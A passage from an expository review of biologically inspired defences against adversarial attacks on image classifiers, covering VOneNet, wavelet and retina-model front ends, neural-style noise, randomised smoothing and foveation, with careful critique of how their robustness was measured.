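Removing the high-frequency filters made the network easier to attack, which suggests that the front end doesn't protect it by blurring alone. The front end might blur out an attacker's finest patterns, because the finest stripes an image can hold repeat every two pixels and no filter in the bank prefers stripes finer than one every five pixels. If this were the only protection, removing the high-frequency filters should have made the network harder to attack. However, the network also lost 4.7 points of accuracy on unaltered images, which could by itself explain its lower accuracy under attack. Accuracy on noisy and blurred images rose, as expected from a coarser filter bank.

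Complex cells appear to matter more. Replacing them with simple cells slightly raised accuracy on unaltered and corrupted images but lowered accuracy under attack by 4.5 points, and by nearly eight points at 1/255. Unexpectedly, networks with 64 or 128 filters withstood attacks better than the standard model with 512, though they did worse on unaltered images.

Other evidence suggests that the general shape of the filters matters more than the monkey data. *Gabor Layers Enhance Network Robustness* (2019) replaced early layers with layers of Gabor-shaped filters that did not depend on V1 recordings, and accuracy under attack improved. These layers had a smaller Lipschitz constant, which is the largest factor by which a layer can magnify a change in its input. A smaller constant limits how much the layer can magnify an attacker's changes, whether or not its filters resemble a monkey's.

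### A retest at 8/255

Su and Kempe (2023), in *Wavelets Beat Monkeys at Adversarial Robustness*, tested the V1 front end at 8/255, the usual L-infinity perturbation limit for CIFAR-10. They put it in front of a small convolutional network and attacked the combined model with 20 steps of PGD, averaging ten gradients at each step to deal with the noise. They compared it with an adversarially trained network of similar size and with their own front end, based on the wavelet scattering transform.

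The scattering transform convolves an image with short waves of several sizes and orientations, takes the magnitude of each response, averages it locally, and repeats the process on the result. Mathematicians chose the waves without using neural recordings. Su and Kempe added Gaussian noise of the same strength everywhere and tuned only its strength.

| Model | Unaltered images | PGD | AutoAttack |
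|---|---|---|---|
| V1 front end with V1 noise | 58.7% | 9.5% | 27.6% |
| Random filters with V1 noise | 68.3% | 0.1% | 11.3% |
| Wavelets, noise of 0.1 | 56.3% | 20.7% | 39.8% |
| Wavelets, noise of 0.2 | 46.1% | 24.8% | 39.9% |
| Adversarial training | 58.1% | 31.5% | 26.2% |

Under PGD the V1 model scored 9.5%, slightly below the 10% expected from guessing among ten classes, and adversarial training scored more than three times as much. Su and Kempe still call the V1 model's robustness genuine, because an ordinary network drops to zero at this budget. The result for random filters supports them, since accuracy fell almost to zero even though those filters were also fixed and had the same kind of noise. So noise alone doesn't explain the V1 model's score, and the choice of Gabor filters also matters.

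The wavelets did better still. With noise of 0.1, their accuracy on unaltered images was close to the V1 model's, and their accuracy under PGD was more than twice as high. The two front ends are similar, though the paper's title presents the result as a defeat for monkeys. The usual scattering wavelets look much like Gabor filters, and the magnitude of a response is the square root of the sum of two squared filter outputs, which is the complex-cell formula up to a constant. The wavelet model lacks V1's measured statistics, but Dapello and colleagues' test with uniform settings had already suggested that those were unnecessary.

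The comparison doesn't show why the wavelet front end did better. It reduces each image to 8 by 8 positions, whereas the V1 front end kept all 32 by 32, and Su and Kempe tuned the noise for one but used the default for the other. All the networks were small, including the adversarially trained one. The experiment is good evidence that VOneNet no longer nearly matches adversarial training when the budget is larger, but weaker evidence about which front end is best.

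### Why AutoAttack gave the higher figures

AutoAttack is supposed to be harder to withstand than PGD. It was for the adversarially trained network, but PGD was harder for every noisy model in the table. A reader who looked only at the last column would conclude that the V1 model beats adversarial training, 27.6% to 26.2%.

Su and Kempe used AutoAttack's version for random models, and the problem is probably the package's criterion for success. Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022) explain in *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* that AutoAttack stops working on an image after a single misclassification. This is correct for a deterministic model, because the same image will fool it again, but a noisy model may have misclassified the image only by chance.

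Suppose a model misclassifies a slightly altered image on 5% of its runs. An attack that checks the image 100 times has a 99.4% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰) of finding at least one mistake. It stops at the first one and returns an image that the model still classifies correctly 95% of the time. In these tests PGD doesn't stop at the first mistake, so it keeps pushing the image further into the wrong class. Croce and Hein had seen a related problem with the package's FAB attack. They left it out for random models because it returns images right at the boundary between two classes, where a small variation in the model undoes the misclassification.

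Sitawarin and colleagues studied a defence that applies random transformations to CIFAR-10 images and measured 61.1% accuracy under AutoAttack but 33.8% under a plain attack with averaged gradients. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) also found higher accuracy under AutoAttack's version for random models than under PGD with averaged gradients, and traced the difference to the way the package selects its examples. Testing each candidate 20 times and keeping the one that fooled the model most often lowered measured accuracy by up to ten points, to about the level found with PGD. The lower figure is therefore the one to use, and for the V1 model that is 9.5%.

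### Is the remaining robustness real?

Hoak, Li and McDaniel (2025), in *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness*, wanted to run AutoAttack on a large collection of vision models but had to drop all seven VOne models because it would not run on them. They attributed this to altered or masked gradients, and suspected that earlier work had overestimated the VOne models' robustness.

The suspicion is reasonable, but a failed run does not measure the models' robustness. Su and Kempe did get AutoAttack to run on a V1 front end, so the failure may have come from the software or settings. Hoak and colleagues also used budgets of at most 1/255, so even a successful run would not have tested the models at the larger budgets where their weakness is clearest.

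Dapello and colleagues made several checks whose results count against the charge of gradient masking. They wrote the noise in a form that leaves gradients intact and averaged ten gradients per step, which lowered accuracy from 36.4% to 30.3% at a budget of 1/255. Larger budgets always lowered accuracy further, eventually to zero, and attacks with many steps did more damage than attacks with one. They then searched for a stronger version of the same attack on a sample of 500 images. The best step size and 128 gradients per step lowered accuracy from 29.2% to 26.0%, compared with 0.8% for ResNet50. Raising the number of steps to 1,000 lowered it by another half a point, and several random restarts made no further difference. With the noise switched off, a different kind of attack that follows the boundary between classes gave nearly the same scores as PGD.

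The checks follow advice in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), which also recommends fixing the randomness and confirming that attacks then succeed. They make it unlikely that the whole 25-point gap at 1/255 is an illusion. But they are not conclusive, because Popovic and colleagues had shown that masking in networks with injected noise can occur without the symptoms such checks look for, and because most of the checks varied the settings of one attack. Changing the attack can matter much more. On ImageNet-like photographs with a budget of 16/255, Sitawarin and colleagues' random transformations kept 70.8% accuracy under an ordinary averaged-gradient attack, but only 6.3% once the attack had a better loss function and optimiser. On CIFAR-10 the same improvements lowered accuracy by only four points, so a better attack could reduce VOneNet's accuracy sharply, but it may not.

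### Adding the retina and the thalamus

The retina and LGN process visual signals before they reach V1. *Explicitly Modeling Subcortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness* (Piper, Oliveira and Marques, 2025) adds a model of this stage before the V1 block. The resulting network is called an Early Vision Network, or EVNet. The retina and LGN model has four channels. Three imitate parvocellular (P) cells, which compare colours such as red and green, and one imitates magnocellular (M) cells, which are insensitive to colour.

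The image first goes through light adaptation, which subtracts its average brightness x̄ and divides by it:

x_LA = (x − x̄)/x̄

Doubling the brightness of every pixel therefore changes nothing. Each channel then applies a filter shaped like a narrow bump minus a broader and shallower one, so that light in the centre excites the cell and light around it has the opposite effect:

w(x, y) = exp(−(x² + y²)/r_c²) − (k_s/k_c) · exp(−(x² + y²)/r_s²)

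where r_c and r_s are the radii of centre and surround, and k_s/k_c is their relative strength. Finally, contrast normalisation divides each response by the typical size of the responses near it:

x_CN = x_DoG / (c₅₀ + √(w_CN ∗ x_DoG²))ⁿ

Here x_DoG is the filter's output, w_CN is a Gaussian window that averages over the neighbourhood, c₅₀ sets how sensitive the cell is, and n sets how strongly the cell compresses the signal. The stage adds its own noise before the signal reaches V1.

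Piper and colleagues used an automated search to choose constants that would match six average properties of real LGN cells. Some properties matched well and others poorly. The simulated P cells had centres with a radius of 0.041 degrees, against 0.042 in recordings, but their response stopped increasing once a pattern reached a radius of 0.094 degrees, against 0.236 in recordings.

Piper, Oliveira and Marques (2024) tested an earlier version only against common corruptions on small images, in *Explicitly Modeling Pre-Cortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness*. For the 2025 version, they ran the PGD attacks from the VOneNet study on ImageNet and added larger budgets. Accuracy under the L-infinity attacks fell as follows.

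| Budget | ResNet50 | VOneResNet50 | EVResNet50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.4% | 72.9% | 70.4% |
| 1/1020 | 23.4% | 62.6% | 62.7% |
| 1/255 | 0.4% | 30.4% | 38.8% |
| 4/255 | 0.2% | 1.2% | 3.0% |
| 16/255 | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

At a perturbation size of 1/255, the retrained VOneResNet50 scored almost exactly what Dapello and colleagues had reported. Adding the retina and LGN raised that score by 8.4 points but lowered the score on unaltered images by 2.5 points. Neither front end offered useful protection at 4/255, the perturbation size used to train the comparison model in both studies. The gradients again appeared usable for the attack. More steps helped it until about 32, and averaging 64 gradients instead of ten made little difference.

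The front end also improved the accuracy of two other networks at 1/255, EfficientNet-B0 from 2.0% to 31.1% and CORnet-Z from 0.7% to 19.0%. They lost more accuracy on unaltered images, 6.7 and 8.5 points respectively.

### An EVNet without V1

Surprisingly, removing the V1 block from the EVNet barely changed its overall robustness score, an average over attacks, corruptions and changes of artistic style, which went from 44.6% to 44.3%. Accuracy under the six weaker attacks fell from 53.8% to 51.8%, still slightly above VOneResNet50's 50.5%. Accuracy on corrupted and unaltered images rose by about a point. A network with a simulated retina and LGN but no V1 is thus about as robust as one with a simulated V1 and no retina.

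Piper and colleagues' measurements give little support to their suggestion that normalisation makes the network less sensitive to perturbations. Leaving out contrast normalisation changed accuracy under attack by 0.3 points, and leaving out light adaptation raised it by 1.3. Removing the M cells did not clearly reduce it either. Removing the P cells did, but it also took away all colour and cut accuracy on unaltered images by nearly ten points. The only other component whose removal clearly reduced robustness was the noise in the new stage.

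The practical case for these front ends is that they can be combined with training methods. Piper and colleagues tried PRIME, a form of data augmentation that trains a network on randomly transformed images. The attack column below averages all twelve attacks, including those with the larger budgets.

| Model | White-box attacks | Common corruptions | Unaltered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 8.3% | 39.1% | 75.4% |
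| ResNet50 with PRIME | 14.3% | 52.6% | 76.0% |
| EVResNet50 | 28.3% | 41.9% | 70.4% |
| EVResNet50 with PRIME | 30.7% | 53.2% | 72.0% |
| Adversarially trained ResNet50 | 31.3% | 32.5% | 62.4% |

PRIME alone scored 36.5% overall, and PRIME with the EVNet front end scored 42.7%. The two methods mostly improve different kinds of robustness. Adding the front end to PRIME gained 16.4 points under attack but only 0.6 on corruptions, where PRIME's augmentation had already produced nearly all of the improvement. The front end's retina and LGN stages account for little of the combined gain, since a VOneNet, which lacks them, scored 42.1% with PRIME.

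With PRIME, the EVNet came within a percentage point of adversarial training's accuracy under attack and was far more accurate on unaltered and corrupted images. But the average again overstates how well the front end resists stronger attacks. Without PRIME, EVResNet50 averaged 53.8% on the six weaker attacks and about 2.7% on the six stronger ones, so its 28.3% average comes almost entirely from perturbations of 1/255 or less and their counterparts in the other norms.

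## Random noise modelled on neurons

Most of VOneNet's robustness depends on the random noise in its simulated V1. If an animal sees the same picture twice, a neuron in its visual cortex usually fires a different number of spikes each time. Over many repeats, the variance of this count roughly equals its mean, as in a Poisson process, where spikes occur independently at a fixed average rate.

Carandini (2004), in *Amplification of Trial-to-Trial Response Variability by Neurons in Visual Cortex*, found that the voltage inside neurons in visual cortex varies much less from trial to trial than their firing does. A threshold between voltage and firing explains the difference, because it turns small, constant voltage fluctuations into a firing rate whose variance grows with its mean. Carandini did not know whether this amplification has a computational advantage. Festa, Aschner and colleagues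 (2021), in *Neuronal variability reflects probabilistic inference tuned to natural image statistics*, describe a theory that variability represents the brain's uncertainty about what it sees, and contrast it with the common view that variability harms the neural code.

Dapello and colleagues took VOneNet's noise level from recordings of primate V1. In a window of 25 milliseconds, the neurons fired 0.324 spikes on average in response to an image and 0.073 without one. If the variance is also 0.324, the standard deviation is √0.324 ≈ 0.57, which is larger than the signal. A Poisson neuron with this mean would fire no spikes at all in 72% of such windows. VOneNet rescales its units to these averages and then replaces each response r with a random draw from

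R ~ N(r, r)

a Gaussian whose mean and variance are both r. Each unit has its own independent noise.

### Three experiments with VOneNet's noise

When Dapello and colleagues removed the noise from the front end and retrained the network, its average accuracy under white-box attack fell from 51.1% to about 20.5%. An ordinary ResNet50 scored 16.4%. At an L-infinity budget of 1/255, the network's accuracy was about 1% without noise, compared with 30.3% with it. Removing the noise raised accuracy on unaltered images by 2.6 percentage points.

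The noise did much less on its own. When Dapello and colleagues added the same kind of noise after the first block of an ordinary ResNet50, the network improved by fewer than 9 points, averaged over attacks and common corruptions. VOneNet's full front end improved it by 18 points, and the front end without noise by about 3.5, so at least 5.5 points came from combining the two. One possible reason is that a trainable first layer can learn redundant units whose independent noise averages out. VOneNet's fixed filters can't adapt in this way. Fixing the filters isn't enough, though, since fixed random filters with V1 noise had failed in the wavelet comparison.

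In the third experiment, the network trained with noise but ran without it during the attack and the test, and it kept more than half of the gain. This is good evidence that the noise does more than confuse the attacker, because the attacked network was deterministic and its gradients did not vary between runs. The later layers had apparently learned to use features that survive noise. Adding noise to the images during training did not have this effect. A ResNet50 trained on noisy images and on images in altered artistic styles scored 52.6% on common corruptions but only 17.3% under white-box attack.

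### Overlapping clouds

The rest of the gain requires noise at the time of the attack. Dapello, Feather and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Population Geometry Reveals the Role of Stochasticity in Robust Perception*, explain geometrically why this noise helps. A noisy network produces different activations each time it processes an image, so each image corresponds to a cloud of points. If an attack shifts the cloud by much less than its width, the clean and attacked clouds overlap, and later layers can hardly separate them.

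If an attack raises the mean response of one unit by 0.05 and leaves the standard deviation of its noise at 0.57, the best guess from a single response about whether the image was clean or attacked is right about 52% of the time. With a thousand such units, all shifted by 0.05 and each with independent noise, the best guess is right 92% of the time. Accuracy depends on the Euclidean length of the whole shift divided by the standard deviation of the noise, so the overlap between clean and attacked responses hides an attack only when the whole shift is small relative to the noise.

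Dapello, Feather and colleagues trained linear classifiers to separate the noisy activations of clean images from those of attacked versions of the same images. For VOneResNet50, they used ten images with 5,000 samples each. The two sets of activations were harder to separate when the perturbation budget was smaller.

They also measured capacity, which is roughly how many clouds a linear classifier can separate per dimension of a layer. In a network without noise, each clean image is a single point and capacity is at its maximum of 2. In VOneResNet50, capacity was only 0.13 immediately after the noise but recovered to 0.91 in the last layer before classification. Weak attacks barely changed capacity relative to clean images. Adversarial training instead kept the effect of a perturbation small as it passed through the layers.

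However, the capacity measurements don't isolate what makes a change adversarial, because random perturbations gave largely the same pattern even though they are far less effective at fooling a network. The attacks in the geometric analyses also used single noisy gradients, whereas for the accuracy tests Dapello, Feather and colleagues averaged eight gradients per step, or 64 on CIFAR-10.

Too much noise makes images of different classes overlap as well. On CIFAR-10, the researchers varied the noise's standard deviation from 0.01 to 10 in a layer with an average activation of 0.42. Accuracy on unaltered images fell as the noise increased, while accuracy under attack was highest at intermediate levels.

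The same approach worked for sound. A network that recognised spoken words, with noise added after a simulated ear, was only slightly less robust than an adversarially trained one in tests on 100 clips at a time, and it took 18 hours to train instead of 114. Adding noise only during training also helped. With the noise turned off, that network's clouds resembled those of the adversarially trained one. Overlap therefore explains only part of the benefit, and training with noise also seems to teach the network to limit the effect of perturbations.

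### A proof with plain Gaussian noise

Randomised smoothing uses plain Gaussian noise, with no biological model, and comes with a proof. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, start with any classifier, add Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to every value in the image, and repeat this many times. The smoothed classifier's answer is the class that the original classifier chooses most often. If that class has probability p_A and the runner-up has probability p_B, no perturbation with an L2 length below

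R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

can change the answer. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, which converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With noise of 0.5 and a top-class probability of 0.9, the runner-up's probability is at most 0.1. The two inverse values are 1.28 and −1.28, so the certified radius is 0.25 × 2.56 = 0.64.

The proof makes the idea of overlapping clouds exact. A perturbation δ shifts the cloud of noisy images by its own length. Among all classifiers that give the correct class a probability of 0.9, the easiest to fool has a flat boundary at right angles to the shift. Its probability for the correct class falls to

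Φ(1.28 − ‖δ‖₂/σ)

A shift of 0.3 leaves this at 75%, and a shift of 0.64 reduces it to 50%, where the attacker can force a tie. Every other classifier does at least as well, so the proof does not depend on the network's internal structure.

A radius of 0.64 is small for a large image. If the change is spread evenly over the 150,528 values of an ImageNet photograph, each value can change by only about 0.42/255. Changing every value by 4/255 gives an L2 length of 6.1, almost ten times the radius. Cohen and colleagues certified these shares of ImageNet images, choosing the best noise level for each radius.

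| L2 radius | Accuracy on unaltered images | Certified accuracy | Noise σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% | 49% | 0.25 |
| 1.0 | 57% | 37% | 0.50 |
| 2.0 | 57% | 19% | 0.50 |
| 3.0 | 44% | 12% | 1.00 |

Certified accuracy is a lower bound on robustness, whereas accuracy under attack is an upper bound, so these figures can't be compared directly with VOneNet's. Certification is also slow, because nobody can calculate the probabilities exactly for a neural network. Cohen and colleagues estimated them from 100,000 noisy copies of each image, which took 110 seconds and left at most a 0.1% chance of certifying too large a radius. A prediction without a certificate used 100 copies and took 0.15 seconds. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) notes that symmetric Gaussian noise certifies only L2 balls, and that researchers have tried other kinds of noise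 to certify other shapes.

Smoothing succeeds where Goodfellow and colleagues' noisy training failed, partly because it keeps adding noise after training and the noise is much larger than the attack. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 in every value of an ImageNet photograph typically has an L2 length of 194, about 300 times the certified radius in the example.

VOneNet has no such guarantee. Its noise is added after the filters and varies with the strength of the signal, and the network classifies each image from a single run instead of a vote over many. A version with constant Gaussian noise could probably have a guarantee, because the front end is fixed and has a calculable limit on how much it magnifies a change in the image. The proof would then apply to the front end's output, and dividing the guaranteed radius by that limit would give a radius in pixels. Noise that grows with the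 signal, as in real neurons, makes the proof harder to apply.

### Noise shaped by attacks

Real neurons, unlike VOneNet's units, also share some of their noise. Lin, Okun and colleagues (2015), in *The Nature of Shared Cortical Variability*, found that two fluctuating factors explained much of the shared variability in visual cortex: one that scales all the neurons' responses together and one that adds a different offset to each. *Deciphering neuronal variability across states reveals dynamic sensory encoding* reports a larger shared component in V1 than in other areas. Shared noise does not average out across units, so it could hide an attack better than independent noise if it shifted activations in the same direction as the attack.

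In *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness*, Preble, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026) tested this idea on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing. They trained a network with three convolutional layers, attacked its training images and calculated the covariance of the resulting changes in the second layer's activations. This covariance describes how much each unit's activation changed and which units changed together. They then added Gaussian noise with the same covariance to that layer, froze the layers up to that point and retrained the rest on unaltered images.

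For comparison, they either kept each unit's own variance but removed the correlations ("diagonal" noise), or gave every unit equal, independent noise. All three kinds of noise had the same average variance per unit. AutoPGD is the self-adjusting form of PGD that AutoAttack uses. At a budget of 0.16, accuracy was as follows:

| Attack | Full covariance | Diagonal | Equal noise | No noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
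| AutoPGD | 33% | 8% | 4% | 0% |
| PGD | 35% | 13% | 9% | 0% |
| One-step | 50% | 39% | 35% | 16% |
| Square (black-box) | 75% | 71% | 59% | 6% |

The paper also reports 55% accuracy for full-covariance noise under AutoPGD. One sentence gives the budget as 0.166, but this conflicts with the 33% accuracy reported at 0.16, and other passages give 54% or 55% at 0.10. The 55% was therefore measured at a budget of 0.10, about 26/255.

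Preble and colleagues list only the budget for each attack and do not mention averaging gradients over the noise. If each step followed the gradient from a single random draw, the reported accuracies are probably too high. The comparison between kinds of noise could also be misleading, because noise concentrated in the directions that attacks use may disturb the gradients more than equal noise does. Under Square, which uses no gradients, the advantage of full-covariance over diagonal noise shrank from 25 points to 4. This fits that explanation but doesn't prove it, since Square is also less reliable against models whose outputs change between queries. The gradients were clearly of some use, because AutoPGD, which follows them, did far more damage than Square.

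Noise could protect the network without being modelled on adversarial attacks. Preble and colleagues also calculated the covariance from the network's responses to images with Gaussian noise. Accuracy under AutoPGD was then 69% instead of 72% at a budget of 0.04, and 33% instead of 25% at 0.18. This noise resembles what random pixel noise becomes after passing through two layers. Adding Gaussian noise directly to the images generally protected the network better at low and medium budgets, but not at high ones.

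The benefit of correlated noise did not extend to the first layer, where diagonal noise gave 56% accuracy under AutoPGD at a budget of 0.10, compared with 49% for full-covariance noise. Adversarial training was more effective than shaped noise, with 74% accuracy under PGD at the same budget, compared with 57%.

### How much of the benefit needs biology

The exact form of neural noise contributes little to robustness. Dapello, Feather and colleagues built a version of VOneResNet50 with constant Gaussian noise whose standard deviation equalled the average response of the front end. It was only marginally less robust than the original, and they concluded that Poisson-like noise was not necessary. But Poisson-like noise may be easier to tune, because on CIFAR-10, accuracy under attack levelled off as this noise increased, whereas too much Gaussian noise reduced it.

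Recordings helped to set the noise level in VOneNet, but a search can also set it. Dapello, Feather and colleagues had no suitable recordings for the speech network, so they tried several noise levels and chose the one that made the network most robust. At that level, the noise was about as large as the average signal. VOneNet predicts the average responses of V1 neurons about equally well with and without noise, so a closer match to V1 doesn't explain why noise is useful.

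Biology deserves more credit for the combination of noise with V1-like filters, which worked much better than noise in an ordinary first layer. But wavelets, which were not derived from neural recordings, also worked well with Gaussian noise. Correlated noise may be an exception, though Preble and colleagues took their correlations from an artificial network, using matched clean and altered images that a brain would not have. A more direct test would add noise with the correlations measured in V1 to VOneNet and compare it with independent noise of the same strength, using attacks that average gradients over many draws of the noise.

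## Uneven sampling, eye movements and multi-resolution ensembles

The visual cortex never responds to a picture in quite the same way twice, partly because of neural noise and partly because the eyes move. Vision is sharp only at the fovea, a small patch of the retina. *Vision encoders should be image size agnostic and task driven* (2025) says the fovea covers a circle of 1 to 2 degrees around the direction of gaze. Resolution drops quickly outside it, so the eyes jump from point to point to collect detail. The jumps are called saccades, and the pauses between them are called fixations.

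Receptive fields also grow with distance from the centre of gaze, and even at the centre V1 has fields of several sizes. Reddy, Pant and colleagues (2020), in *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Adversarial Robustness*, relied on an estimate of five sizes in the fovea, with diameters from about 1.3 to 21 minutes of arc (a minute is a sixtieth of a degree). People therefore see many versions of an object, differing in position and blur, whereas an ordinary classifier gets one uniformly sharp image.

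The linear unit from the first section shows why this might help. Changes matched to the signs of its weights moved its output by 5.9. If the image then shifts by a few pixels, each change is multiplied by a different weight. If the new weights are unrelated to the original ones, the effect drops to about 0.015. The network can still recognise the object because it was trained on objects in many positions.

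But the shift protects only against an attacker who doesn't know about it. Suppose the system averages its output over five known views, and each view pairs a given pixel with an unrelated weight. The attacker can add up the five weights for each pixel and follow the sign of the sum, which moves the average output by 2.2, or 37.5% of 5.9. Using five views therefore makes the attack 2.7 times harder for someone who knows the views, compared with 388 times harder for someone who doesn't. Tests of foveated models mean little unless we know whether the attacker computed gradients through the sampling.

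### Cropping around the object

Luo, Boix and colleagues (2015), in *Foveation-based Mechanisms Alleviate Adversarial Examples*, used the simplest kind of foveation, in which they cut out a region of the image, enlarged it to the network's input size and discarded the rest. They tested three networks on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images and counted an answer as correct if the right class was among the five highest-scoring classes.

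The attacks searched for the smallest perturbation of each image that caused an error, using either a numerical optimiser or the sign of the gradient. The optimiser reduced AlexNet's accuracy from 78.4% to 0.5%. Cropping the attacked images to a hand-drawn box around the object restored accuracy to 78.0%. Using three crops chosen by a saliency model, which predicts the regions that attract attention, restored it to 70.8%.

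These recoveries look better than they are because the smallest successful perturbation leaves an image only just on the wrong side of a class boundary, where almost any alteration may push it back. When Luo and colleagues used a fixed budget of about 5/255 with the sign attack, cropping to the object raised AlexNet's accuracy from 8.6% to 52.3%.

The attacker had also computed the perturbation for the whole image. When Luo and colleagues computed it for the object crop instead, accuracy on that crop fell from 81.9% to 1.8%, and they acknowledged that a foveated network has adversarial examples of its own. Moving the crop slightly brought accuracy back up to 76.8%. So the defence worked as long as the defender chose the crop after the attacker had computed the perturbation. They did not test an attacker who averages gradients over the possible crops. The 2018 survey *Threat of Adversarial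 Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* noted that foveation had not yet been shown to work against more powerful attacks.

### Attacks through the sampling

Reddy and colleagues did compute gradients through the sampling. Their "retinal fixations" model resamples the image so that pixels are densest at a fixation point and sparser further away, as cones are in the retina. Their "cortical fixations" model takes four square crops around the point, 40 to 240 pixels wide, resizes them all to 40 by 40 and processes them in separate branches. Both models train on random fixation points. At test time they average the scores from five fixed points, so the attacker faces no randomness. In another experiment the points were random, and the attack averaged five gradients.

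Most experiments used ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes and PGD with only five steps. The retinal model scored as follows in one of them.

| L-infinity budget | One-step attack | PGD |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3/255 | 85.0% | 84.0% |
| 2.6/255 | 69.8% | 60.0% |
| 5.1/255 | 54.0% | 23.6% |
| 12.8/255 | 37.8% | 1.4% |

This experiment counted an attack as successful only if the correct class dropped out of the top three. Random guessing among ten classes would put the correct class in the top three 30% of the time, so the model was already doing worse than chance at a perturbation budget of 5.1/255. The cortical model did somewhat better at that budget, with 34.4%.

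Across all the attacks, the two mechanisms improved on the best baseline by 0 to 30 percentage points at budgets up to 5.1/255, but made little difference at larger budgets. On CIFAR-10 they were less robust than an adversarially trained network, and their accuracy was about zero at 12.8/255. The retinal model lost almost no accuracy on unaltered images. On the full ImageNet it scored 62.9%, compared with 59.5% for a standard ResNet and 56.3% for the cortical model.

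One of the baselines averaged five plain crops, much as Luo and colleagues had done. The retinal model consistently outperformed it, and Reddy and colleagues concluded that applying a network to different regions does not by itself improve robustness. Shrinking and enlarging the image uniformly reduced robustness, so the gain probably comes from the uneven sampling. Reddy and colleagues suggest that uneven sampling makes the network rely on larger features. Applying the retinal and cortical mechanisms in sequence was no better than using either alone.

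### Blurring the periphery

Shah and Raj (2023), in *Training on Foveated Images Improves Robustness to Adversarial Attacks*, kept every pixel in place and lowered the quality of the image away from the fixation point. Their transform, R-Blur, first adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.125. It then makes a colour copy and a grey copy, blurs each more strongly towards the edges, and mixes them so that colour fades with distance. For a pixel at (x, y) and a fixation point at (x_f, y_f), the distance e and the width σ of the blur are

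e = max(|x − x_f|, |y − y_f|) / W

σ = 0.05 · W · (1 − D(e))

where W is the width of the visual field and D(e) is an estimate of human acuity at that distance. In a 224-pixel image σ reaches about 11 pixels. A blur that wide shrinks the noise from 0.125 to about 0.003, so strong noise survives only near the fixation point.

Shah and Raj trained networks on CIFAR-10, ImageNet and Ecoset (1.4 million photographs of everyday objects), then attacked them with 25 steps of AutoPGD, computing gradients through the blur. The ImageNet results are averaged over L-infinity budgets from 0.5/255 to 2/255 and L2 budgets up to 2.

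| Model | White-box attacks | Common corruptions | Unaltered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 0.1% | 33.6% | 70.3% |
| Retinal resampling | 2.2% | 32.5% | 67.7% |
| V1 front end of VOneNet | 11.9% | 35.8% | 68.7% |
| R-Blur | 17.2% | 39.0% | 60.5% |
| Adversarial training | 43.5% | 34.2% | 61.3% |

R-Blur was the most robust of the biologically inspired models, but adversarial training was two and a half times as accurate under attack and slightly more accurate on unaltered images. R-Blur did better on common corruptions. The second row shows the retinal method of Reddy and colleagues, which lost most of its benefit on a thousand classes.

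Shah and Raj removed one component at a time and found that the noise contributed most to robustness, followed by the uneven blur and then the use of five fixations instead of one. A uniform blur of nearly the maximum width improved robustness only very slightly, so the unevenness itself helps. They also certified R-Blur with randomised smoothing. A network trained on plain Gaussian noise had slightly higher certified accuracy when the certification noise matched the training noise, but R-Blur did better when the certification noise was twice as strong.

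The attack's handling of noise and gaze is less satisfactory. Shah and Raj drew the noise once and used it for every image, then reported that averaging ten gradients made no difference, which is expected if the noise was already fixed. They used DeepGaze-III, a network that predicts where people look, to choose five fixation points on the unaltered image, and kept those points during and after the attack. A deployed system would have to choose them from the image it receives, which the attacker has altered.

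This matters because accuracy depends considerably on the fixation point. Counting an image as correct if any of 49 fixation points gave the right answer raised accuracy on unaltered ImageNet images by ten percentage points. An attacker might therefore gain by shifting the fixation point to a place where the model makes mistakes, but the experiments don't settle whether this would help the attack or spoil it.

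### Models that choose where to look

Other designs let the network choose its own fixations. In *On Inherent Adversarial Robustness of Active Vision Systems*, Mukherjee, Ibrayev and Roy (2024) tested two existing systems like this on ImageNet. One of them, GFNet, processes a small version of the whole image and then a sequence of detailed crops. They made adversarial examples against ordinary ResNets with a perturbation budget of 8/255 and gave them to the active systems. GFNet correctly classified 57.8% of the PGD examples made against a ResNet34, compared with about 31.5% for an ordinary ResNet50.

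This is a test of transfer, as Mukherjee and colleagues say, and transfer can be a poor guide to white-box robustness. For example, of the images that Reddy and colleagues' retinal model originally classified correctly, it still classified 93.3% correctly under a transferred attack at 1.3/255 but 56.1% under a direct one.

*Foveation-Guided Dynamic Token Selection for Robust and Efficient Vision Transformers* (Akkaya, Jeeveswaran and colleagues, 2026) builds foveation into a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and represents each as a "token". The model gives every token information at three scales and selects which tokens to process in each layer. On 100 ImageNet classes, it outperformed a standard transformer by an average of 27% across 12 attacks without adversarial training, and one version needed about a third less computation.

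The model either selects a token or doesn't, so a gradient shows how to change the selected tokens but not how to change the selection. An adaptive attack could replace the selection step with a smooth approximation, which Akkaya and colleagues already have because they needed one to train the network. Until such an attack has failed, the 27% is weak evidence of robustness to an informed attacker.

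### Many resolutions at once

Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) made the most ambitious claim for this family of ideas in *Ensemble everything everywhere*. They started from microsaccades, the small involuntary movements the eye makes during a fixation. These span roughly 2 to 100 minutes of arc, and the centre of the eye can resolve about one minute of arc, so even the smallest microsaccade shifts the image by at least one "pixel". The usual explanation is that microsaccades keep the image from fading. Fort and Lakshminarayanan suggested that they also make vision more robust, and that larger saccades help by showing the same object with different amounts of blur and colour.

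Fort and Lakshminarayanan's classifier takes a 32-by-32-pixel CIFAR image, makes copies at resolutions of 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels, and enlarges them all to full size. It adds random noise, shifts each copy by up to three pixels, varies the contrast and colour slightly, and stacks the copies into a single input with 12 channels instead of three. They then fine-tuned a ResNet152 pretrained on ImageNet.

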